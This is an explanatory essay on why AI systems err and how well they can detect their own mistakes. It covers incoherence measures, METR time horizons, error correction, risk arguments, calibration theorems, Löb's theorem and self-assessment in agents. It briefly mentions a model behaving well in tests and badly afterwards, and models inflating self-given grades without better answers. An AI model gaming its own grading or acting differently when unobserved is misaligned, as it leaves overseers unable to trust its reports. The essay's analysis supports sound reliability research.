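Critics object that incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose an early model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009. Incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, but total error falls from 0.20 to 0.01 and systematic error falls by a factor of 100. Someone told only that the successor was more incoherent might expect it to be worse. The researchers accept the distinction between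 the kind of error and its frequency. In an earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, they described models as becoming more "incoherent", and in the revised paper they call the measure "error-incoherence".

The measure also needs a known right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. On open-ended safety questions, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. A model that behaved well during testing and badly afterwards would show no bias in the tests. Some tasks have no single right answer even in principle. A good rock, paper, scissors player chooses moves at random, and a method that treated one move as correct would count this skill as variance.

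Different faults can produce the same inconsistency, and an incoherence score does not distinguish between them. The grid AI might read at noon that a crew is repairing line 12, then switch the line on at six because thousands of later messages have crowded out the warning. It might never have asked whether anyone was working there. Or it might have the warning available but give the crew's safety too little weight. An engineer could test for the first two faults by repeating the warning just before the decision or prompting the AI to seek more information. If neither changed the outcome, the engineer would have to change how the AI weighed safety.

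The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that systems that consistently optimise one fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, and developers routinely make them by training for it. AI companies are also training hard for reliable work on long tasks.

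The paper qualifies its conclusion. Bias combines the model's departure from its training objective with the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. The researchers believe that the objective was essentially right in their tasks. Where it is wrong, they expect its flaws to dominate the error as models become more capable, because the variance and the model's own departures from the objective shrink while the objective stays wrong. The grid AI that leaves the valley dark would do so more consistently as it improved.

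The finding about reasoning length is the firmest because it held across every kind of task tested, while the results on model size are mixed. Neither gives much reason to expect that a superintelligence would fail by accident rather than by deliberately pursuing a wrong target, because the tests measured how models miss a correct one.

### What repeating a task can expose

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If the grid AI averages four forecasts at a time, its variance falls from 500 to 125 and its error from 900 to 525. The squared bias stays at 400, because the result is still about 20 megawatts too high however many forecasts the AI averages. Bias now accounts for about three-quarters of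 the error, up from less than half.

Voting does the same for questions that have distinct answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model that is right with probability *p* on each attempt answers it 11 times independently. The majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

If the model is right 70% of the time, the vote is right about 92% of the time, but if the model is right 10% of the time, the vote is right about 0.03% of the time. Voting makes the more frequent answer even more likely to win, whether or not it is true.

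Agreement between attempts can therefore be a misleading measure of confidence. The model with a 10% chance of being right will give the same wrong answer 11 times in a row 31% of the time, while the model with a 70% chance will give the right answer all 11 times only 2% of the time. A system that relied on unanimity would assign more confidence to the model that is usually wrong.

An accuracy of 70% over a whole test also doesn't show whether voting over repeated attempts would help. Voting helps a great deal if the model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, but not at all if it always gets the same 30 questions out of 100 wrong. In the second case, repeated attempts also give no sign of which 30 those are. Real actions are harder to average than forecasts, because the AI cannot throw a switch ten times and keep the average result.

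### Reliability on longer tasks

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures how their success changes with the length of a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unsupervised for eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

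METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the method. The suite has about 230 tasks, the shortest lasting a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

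On METR's earlier suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through both points puts success on one-hour tasks at about 72%, so a manager who had heard only of the five-hour horizon might be surprised when the model fails more than a quarter of them.

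A simple model of failure predicts a much smaller gap. The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. A long task would then consist of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. If the failure rate is λ, the probability of success is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the ratio of the two horizons is fixed:

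$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32.$$

For Opus 4.5 this predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one.

### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

Models sometimes fail at very easy tasks, which partly explains why their 80% horizons are so much shorter than their 50% horizons. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so each failure makes the fitted slope much shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to about 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon thus rose from about 10% of the 50% horizon to more than 22%. This suggests that failures on tasks lasting minutes caused much of the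 model's apparent unreliability on tasks of an hour or two.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If METR lists a four-hour task as a one-hour task, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on an easier task. Such errors lower the 80% horizon by an amount METR finds hard to estimate.

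Even when measured perfectly, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the tasks could expose the inconsistency in the mixed third, but would only have produced more failures on the tasks GPT-5 always failed. Even always choosing the best of several attempts could not have raised its success rate much above two-thirds.

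Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that it declines as a task goes on, so agents do better than Ord's model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, $e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$, which reduces to Ord's model when *k* is 1 and has a declining failure rate when *k* is smaller. A ratio of 9% corresponds to a *k* of about 0.48. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of the cost of AI agents, gives Hamilton's estimates of *k* as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

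A declining error rate does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more dependable as it works. If some tasks are beyond a model at any length and others are well within its ability, it will fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, which flattens the curve in the same way. For self-monitoring, an agent that becomes more dependable as it works might only need to check its early steps carefully, but an agent facing a task beyond its ability needs to recognise that before it starts.

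### The latest horizons and their limits

The newest measurements are too uncertain for fine comparisons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and noted that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos at about 4 hours. The ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons cannot be reliably calculated from these figures, because the 50% horizon is at or beyond the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

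METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon, and the two have lengthened at similar rates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus therefore goes too far when he objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a test demanding only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. But even 80% success is far below the reliability that running a power grid would require. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

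The available data hardly constrain estimates of a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete with 99% reliability. For Opus 4.5, Ord's original model would put this horizon at about 4 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, would put it at about 7 seconds, a difference of nearly 40 times.

Longer horizons reflect some progress in correcting errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Mistakes are easier to correct in software, because a crash shows that something is wrong and the agent can usually try again. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. Bengio and colleagues still list difficulty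 recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems.

AI models do worse on work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, Naam puts the 80% horizon on internal tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates that projections based on METR's benchmark overstate these horizons by factors of 41 and 33. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff would finish the same task much faster, but Naam thinks this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

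### Errors at higher levels of abstraction

As models improve, both the frequency of errors and the level at which they arise may change. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* begins with its author's own typing, in which missing or substituted words are more common than misspellings. People also err at every level above that, from an illogical sentence to a whole program written on a false assumption. Neural networks that generate images work from general features down to pixels. An error near the end spoils a small patch, while one at a more general level might put an extra eye in the middle of a limb.

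According to the essay, a superintelligence will not make stranger mistakes, even though its thinking has more levels, because a modest amount of error correction makes errors much rarer. Suppose a transistor gives the wrong output 10% of the time. A majority vote of three such transistors is wrong 2.8% of the time if their faults are independent. A majority vote of three such groups is wrong 0.23% of the time, and one more round, using 27 transistors in all, reduces this to about 0.0016%. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that once the parts of a computer are reliable enough, this kind of correction can make its errors as rare as anyone likes. An AI that designed itself could apply the same principle to its reasoning for important decisions.

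The argument holds only if the system can recognise its errors. The essay concedes that "error" is hard to define for loose, human-like thought, but holds that spotting a mistake in an idea is often much easier than having the idea. This is true of a proof, which a competent reader can check line by line, but much less true of an assumption that the proof takes for granted. The argument also requires faults to be independent. The 27 transistors fail at different moments, but 27 runs of one model may all start from the same false assumption.

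These conditions are easiest to meet at the lower levels. If the grid AI sends line 17 a command intended for line 7, a second run will probably give a different number, and the plan has the correct one. But if it treats household batteries as thousands of independent loads, every run will produce the same plan, and nothing in the plan will look wrong. A system that corrects itself well would therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be in its concepts and assumptions, even if it had become no more prone to such errors. This is an inference rather than a measured trend, because neither METR's tests nor those in *The Hot Mess of AI* record the level at which an error began. The essay adds that some uncorrected mistakes grow stronger with time and last for years or decades.

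## Why can a system not find all its errors by checking itself?

A system can find many of its errors by checking itself, but each check is more reasoning and can go wrong in the same way as the reasoning it examines. The arguments for this limit vary greatly in strength. Those about shared assumptions and risk estimates apply to any system that acts in the world. A result from probability theory concerns an ideal reasoner, and the theorems of Gödel and Löb have less to do with practical mistakes than people often think.

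### Knowing that there is an error somewhere

Some academic authors admit in the preface that their book certainly contains errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that such an author holds beliefs that each seem reasonable but cannot all be true. She believes every statement in the book, or she would have taken it out. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one statement in this one is false.

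Suppose the book makes 1,000 statements, and she is rightly 99.5% confident of each. She should expect about five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So she can be almost certain that the book contains a mistake without seriously doubting any particular statement.

Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole collection is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes how the philosopher Henry Kyburg instead gave up the principle that anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. A system that states probabilities avoids the contradiction, since it can consistently assign a 99.5% probability to each statement and a 0.7% probability to all of them being true. But it has the same practical problem as the author, because it can know that there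 are about five errors without knowing which statements to change.

Suppose a system checks work that contains five errors, and each round of checking catches 90% of the errors that remain. The expected number left is 0.5 after one round and 0.05 after two. Now suppose one of the five comes from a false belief that the system relies on in every round, so it never catches that error. The expected number left is then 1.4 after one round and 1.04 after two, and further rounds cannot bring it below 1.

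### Checks that share an assumption

On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a nuclear device in a test called Castle Bravo. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but left one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model of the explosion. It supplied most of the energy. If the designers had repeated their calculations, they would have got 4 to 8 megatons again, because the model would still have left out lithium-7.

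Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth had a deeper fault. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through it, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The Castle Bravo designers could in principle have asked what lithium-7 would do, whereas Kelvin lacked the concept he needed to correct his calculation. Looking at the evidence again may not reveal an error either, as when biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

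Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a slip. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

Suppose the grid AI's argument that a switching plan is safe has a 99% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 95% chance of using an adequate model if the theory is adequate, and a 90% chance of containing no calculation errors. The argument then has about an 85% chance of being sound. If the AI rechecks its arithmetic until it has removed every calculation error, this rises to 94%. The remaining 6% is the chance that the theory or the model is inadequate, which rechecking the arithmetic does not reduce.

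Rechecking the arithmetic is still well worth doing. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply wrong doses in about 1–2% of cases, even though the staff knew lives depended on the sums. Another study found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Some errors are harder to find. A widely used search routine in the Java programming language contained a fault for nine years before anyone noticed, because it failed only on very large lists.

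This argument applies to checks that reuse the original assumptions, but a system can check itself in other ways. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents of the same kind. If the grid AI's model implies two small evening surges a month and the meters record nine, something is wrong with the model, even if the AI has never considered that household batteries might act together. The comparison would show the AI that it was missing a concept, but not which one. This works only if the fault affects data that the AI receives and thinks to compare.

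### How far to trust a calculated risk

An engineer who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening has really calculated the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it did. The formula gives

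$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The chance of a flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers would still not be retracted.

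Allowing for a flaw in the argument matters most when the stated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole. Someone who put the chance of a flaw in the argument at one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed also at one in a trillion, would still get a risk of 10⁻²⁴, which is negligible but ten thousand trillion times the stated limit.

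The safety argument for an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, turned out to be flawed. In 1999 physicists put the chance that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, partly because planets and stars have survived billions of years of bombardment by natural particles. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would give it about a 0.3% chance of being unsound. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where such disasters were common, so survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The danger turned out to be small despite the flaw, but the people relying on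 the original report could not have known that.

A system can allow for a mistake in one part of an argument, but Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for a flaw in itself. That takes a higher-level argument, which may also be flawed. The higher-level argument can still change an estimate substantially, even if it is probably wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their own correction is mistaken and that people should take the original figure of 10⁻⁹ at face value. The estimate then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the figure in the original report.

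The larger difficulty is choosing a value for the risk if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that they have very little idea what it should be for the Geneva collider. If it were also one in a billion, the formula would return one in a billion and the correction would disappear. Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Very small probabilities are not always suspect either, since lotteries depend on people calculating them correctly.

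A second argument helps if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings combined several arguments in the published safety case for the Geneva collider. They argued that, according to several theories, any black holes would decay at once. If these theories were wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the evidence from natural collisions would then be reassuring. If they lost their charge as well, black holes of a kind that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. One system can also produce several arguments for the same conclusion, but they help less if they all start from its own understanding of the world.

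The formula also matters for repeated decisions. Suppose the grid AI calculates that each switching operation has a one-in-a-billion chance of blacking out the region, and it carries out 10,000 operations a year. Taken at face value, that is one blackout every 100,000 years. With the numbers used above, the corrected average is one every 100 years, but this average combines two different possibilities. The argument is probably sound, in which case a blackout will almost certainly never happen. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, in which case the AI should expect about ten blackouts a year. The first blackout would reveal the flaw, but that is useful only if the region can recover from it.

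### Why a coherent reasoner expects to be calibrated

Statisticians call a reasoner coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets it considers fair can guarantee it a loss. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent reasoner must expect to be well calibrated, however wrong its picture of the world is.

In Dawid's setting, a forecaster states each day the probability of some event tomorrow, such as rain, knowing how all its earlier forecasts turned out. Someone then selects days on which to test it, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew when it made the forecast. The rule might be to take every day on which it put the chance of rain near 30%. After *k* days, let $p_k$ be the proportion of the selected days on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average of the forecasts for those days. As long as the number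 of selected days grows without limit, the theorem states that

$$\Pi\left(p_k - \pi_k \to 0\right) = 1.$$

Π stands for the forecaster's own probabilities, so the theorem shows only that the forecaster is certain its forecasts will match the weather, not that they will. If it had expected rain on more than 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance, it would already have given a higher figure. It therefore believes that its surprises in one direction will cancel those in the other.

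In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, and the person expects every forecast to be right, but a few days of ordinary weather will prove some of them wrong.

Even a long run of failures need not make a coherent forecaster doubt its calibration. Suppose that each day it names a temperature and gives even odds that tomorrow's maximum will be higher or lower. If the maximum is higher on 80 of the first 100 days, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts run low. The forecaster must treat each result as the toss of a fair coin, so it gave a count that high a probability of less than one in a billion. It must still give even odds that the next maximum will exceed whatever temperature it names.

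Oakes (1985) showed that for any coherent forecaster, one can describe a world in which its forecasts fail, because how often an event happens depends on the forecast and always differs from it. In such a world, it might rain on 80% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance, and the forecaster's theorem about itself would not help.

A common test of statistical software shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for a program that fits statistical models, explains that if the data come from the model itself, the model's 90% intervals will contain the true value 90% of the time. If the intervals miss that rate on simulated data, the test can expose a fault in the code that fits the model. But if the grid AI runs the test on a model of demand that treats household batteries as independent, it will simulate thousands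 of evenings on which the batteries really are independent. The intervals will pass, and only data from real evenings could show that they are too narrow.

If a forecaster's 30% forecasts come true only 20% of the time, lowering them to 20% seems sensible. Strictly, this is incoherent, because the forecaster had already taken its record into account when it arrived at 30%. Dawid thought that the forecaster should lower them anyway and treat its own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, keeping them while they work and revising them when they don't. He admitted that nothing guarantees the revised forecasts will be better.

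Dawid also shows that a coherent reasoner can be calibrated in fact. If the truth is among the hypotheses it takes seriously, then under fairly mild conditions its forecasts will come to match the real frequencies. The danger is that it has left out the true hypothesis altogether. Kadane doubted that anyone could state the complete set of probabilities that the theorem assumes, since that would mean anticipating every future discovery and deciding in advance how to respond to it. No present AI is coherent in this sense, so the theorem does not describe one, but it does show that making a system's beliefs more consistent with one another is not enough to reveal that they are false.

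### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out two theorems that Kurt Gödel proved about such systems. The first is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

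When a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, another system can often prove it. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that mathematicians can add the old system's consistency as a new axiom. The resulting larger system proves the old one consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Even without Gödel's result, a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

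The logician Martin Löb extended the limit from consistency to truth. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "the system *F* can prove the statement φ". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } F \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } F \vdash \varphi,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, if *F* can prove that φ would be true if *F* proved it, then *F* can already prove φ. So *F* cannot establish as a general rule that whatever it proves is true. It can do so only for statements that it has the means to prove anyway. If φ is a contradiction, proving the rule for φ amounts to proving that *F* is consistent, and by Löb's theorem *F* would then prove the contradiction. This gives Gödel's second theorem again.

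Researchers have applied the result to an AI that designs its own successors. Suppose the AI builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the AI must in effect prove that its own axioms yield only truths. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The LessWrong page *Tiling agents* calls the resulting failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

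These theorems rule out one very general kind of proof, but they do not show that any particular practical error is impossible to find. A system can still check an addition, verify a proof line by line or prove that a particular program never divides by zero, and engineers routinely use such checks. The theorems also do not concern facts about the world. If the grid AI believes that line 12 can carry 400 megawatts when a fire has reduced the line's capacity, a proof that the AI's arithmetic is consistent would not correct that belief. And the theorems give humans no clear advantage. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that they show people are not machines, but his critics reply that people face unprovable statements of their own.

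The obstacle would matter more to a system that rewrote itself many times and needed near-certainty at every step. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault, a billion rewrites would introduce about a thousand. Most systems, however, need only checks rather than proof, provided the checks fail rarely and for different reasons from the work they examine.

### When a system doubts its own reasoning

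A general warning about one's reliability can still be useful if it applies more to some conclusions than to others. Philosophers call such a warning higher-order evidence because it concerns whether one's reasoning was sound, while first-order evidence concerns the question itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that inspects some software and concludes, by a sound inference, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. The code is the agent's first-order evidence. A second program with an excellent record then identifies no particular mistake but warns that investigations like this one have usually been defective.

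The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning. If the agent still believes the conclusion, it holds a belief that it judges unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. A designer could prevent it by making the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

Epistemologists disagree about what the agent ought to do. On what Agolli calls defeat views, the warning removes the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up the belief. Michael Titelbaum holds that when a warning is misleading, the agent should keep the belief and revise its judgement about its reasoning. Others hold that the belief and the judgement about its reasoning can both be justified, even though they are in tension. One worry is that keeping the belief makes criticism too easy to dismiss. The agent could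 reason that its conclusion is true and the warning must therefore be misleading, and repeat this for every warning it receives.

The best case for deference, which Agolli develops from the work of the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, does not depend on settling this dispute. Suppose the agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, and that of 1,000 conclusions it is warned about, 900 rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. Score one point for keeping a sound conclusion, minus one for keeping a defective one, and zero for giving a conclusion up. An agent that always obeys the warnings scores 0, while one that always ignores them scores 100 − 900, or −800. Obeying is therefore much the better policy, even though it means giving up 100 sound conclusions.

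### A reliable critic that is wrong when it matters

Agolli then changes only how the agent decides whether to keep a challenged conclusion. The decision now uses an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that the agent's self-assessment cannot access. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 defective ones. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, so it keeps 140 and scores 95 − 45, or 50. It now does better than an agent that obeys every warning.

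The self-assessment uses separate information, such as the result of an imperfect check on the disputed inference. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| Signal and check | Sound | Defective | What the agent does | Verdict of the self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present, check favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
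| Signal present, check unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Signal absent, check favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Signal absent, check unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 defective ones, so it is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. Despite this accuracy, giving it a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. The veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and it would remove 57 sound conclusions along with 44 defective ones.

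The figure of 920 is misleading because 836 of those correct verdicts reject defective conclusions that the agent drops anyway, so the veto makes no difference there. These cases are also easy, since a self-assessment that rejected every conclusion without examining it would be right 900 times. The self-assessment's mistaken rejections are much more common among the disputed cases than elsewhere, because the agent keeps a conclusion only if it has some sign that the reasoning was sound.

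The designer's error was to look only at the critic's record without measuring the other process. That process keeps 95 sound conclusions and drops 855 defective ones, so it sorts 950 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with the self-assessment's 920. Even comparing these totals would not show whether the veto helps, because they include 21 cases where the self-assessment approves a conclusion that the agent drops, and the veto does not affect those.

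### Why training for agreement can hide errors

A designer who saw this result might abandon the veto and reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree. The agent can earn this reward by learning to drop conclusions that deserve criticism, but also by learning to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

Agolli uses a second example to show that a designer cannot tell from the amount of disagreement which change would be an improvement. Two groups each contain 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are sound. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions, so the amount of disagreement is the same. Of the 140 kept, 95 are sound in the first group but only 45 in the second. Making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps would therefore raise its correct verdicts from 900 to 950 in the first group and lower them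 from 900 to 850 in the second. Disagreement can even increase when a system improves, if its self-assessment learns to detect a kind of mistake it used to miss before the rest of the system has adjusted.

Training for agreement can also destroy useful information. In the main example, 44 of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps against its self-assessment are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 that it keeps with approval. The self-assessment is a poor basis for dropping the disputed conclusions but a good one for choosing which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent will report the 140 conclusions to someone else, with the same scoring as before, and can first have any of them thoroughly checked. Each check deducts 0.2 points and removes the conclusion if it is defective. Reporting everything unchecked scores 50, checking all 140 scores 67, and checking only the 101 disputed conclusions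 scores 73.8. If the agent were trained until its self-assessment approved everything it kept, the self-assessment would no longer show which conclusions to check.

Agolli cites experiments in which developers rewarded models according to the grades the models gave their own answers. The grades rose without a matching improvement in the answers.

### How much the example depends on its assumptions

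Agolli chose the numbers to show that a reliable self-assessment can make an agent worse, and he states the assumptions behind them. The most important is probably that keeping a defective conclusion loses as many points as keeping a sound one gains. If it lost twice as many, the agent without a veto would score 95 − 90, or 5, and the agent with one would score 38 − 2, or 36. Among the 101 disputed cases, the veto becomes the better policy once a defective conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times what a sound one gains. The ratio is far higher for a grid AI deciding whether to put current through a line where a crew may be working.

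The signal must also be much more likely to appear in sound cases than in defective ones. If nine conclusions are defective for every sound one, and gains and losses are equal, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to appear in a sound case. Otherwise the agent does no better by keeping the conclusions that show it than by obeying every warning. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If it appeared in 95% of sound cases and 15% of defective ones, the agent would do better to obey, because out of 1,000 conclusions it would otherwise keep 95 sound ones and 135 defective ones.

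Nobody has shown that any present AI is built this way. Agolli argues that existing experiments make it plausible, because models sometimes hold information about their mistakes that they do not report. But those experiments measure whether an answer is correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A model can reach a true answer by a bad argument, or a false one by a good argument from misleading data. His case also requires the signal to keep guiding the agent after a credible warning while staying hidden from its self-assessment, and no study has yet tested for that combination.

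By this argument, an agent still has reason to defer to its self-assessment when it has no good signal or when a mistake would be serious, but a good general record is not enough to show that the self-assessment should overrule the agent. To find out whether it should, a designer would need to examine a sample of the disputed cases and establish independently whether the reasoning in each was sound. The agent cannot do this by running either of its two processes again, since each would only give the same answer. Agolli suggests giving the self-assessment access to the signal while keeping its own checks separate. Until someone has examined a sample of the disputed cases, a warning can justify delaying an action even if it does not justify dropping a belief. The grid AI might still believe that line 12 is clear but wait for an engineer to confirm it before switching the line on.

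## How well do present models know when they are wrong?

Current language models contain information about their own errors, but they use only some of it, and the confidence they state is often far too high. Agolli distinguishes between what someone could recover from a model's internal states, what shapes its decisions, and what shapes its judgements about itself. Different experiments measure each of these, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

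### Signs of error inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer of its network. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether those numbers reveal mistakes. They asked models questions with known answers, marked each reply right or wrong, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the numbers. They tested four Mistral and Llama 3 models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ten sets of questions. For comparison, they asked each model whether its own answer was true.

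They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a method gives two right answers scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC measures only the ordering, so a badly overconfident method can still have a high AUC if its right answers score higher than its wrong ones.

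| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own verdict | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, common sense | 0.40 | 0.92 |
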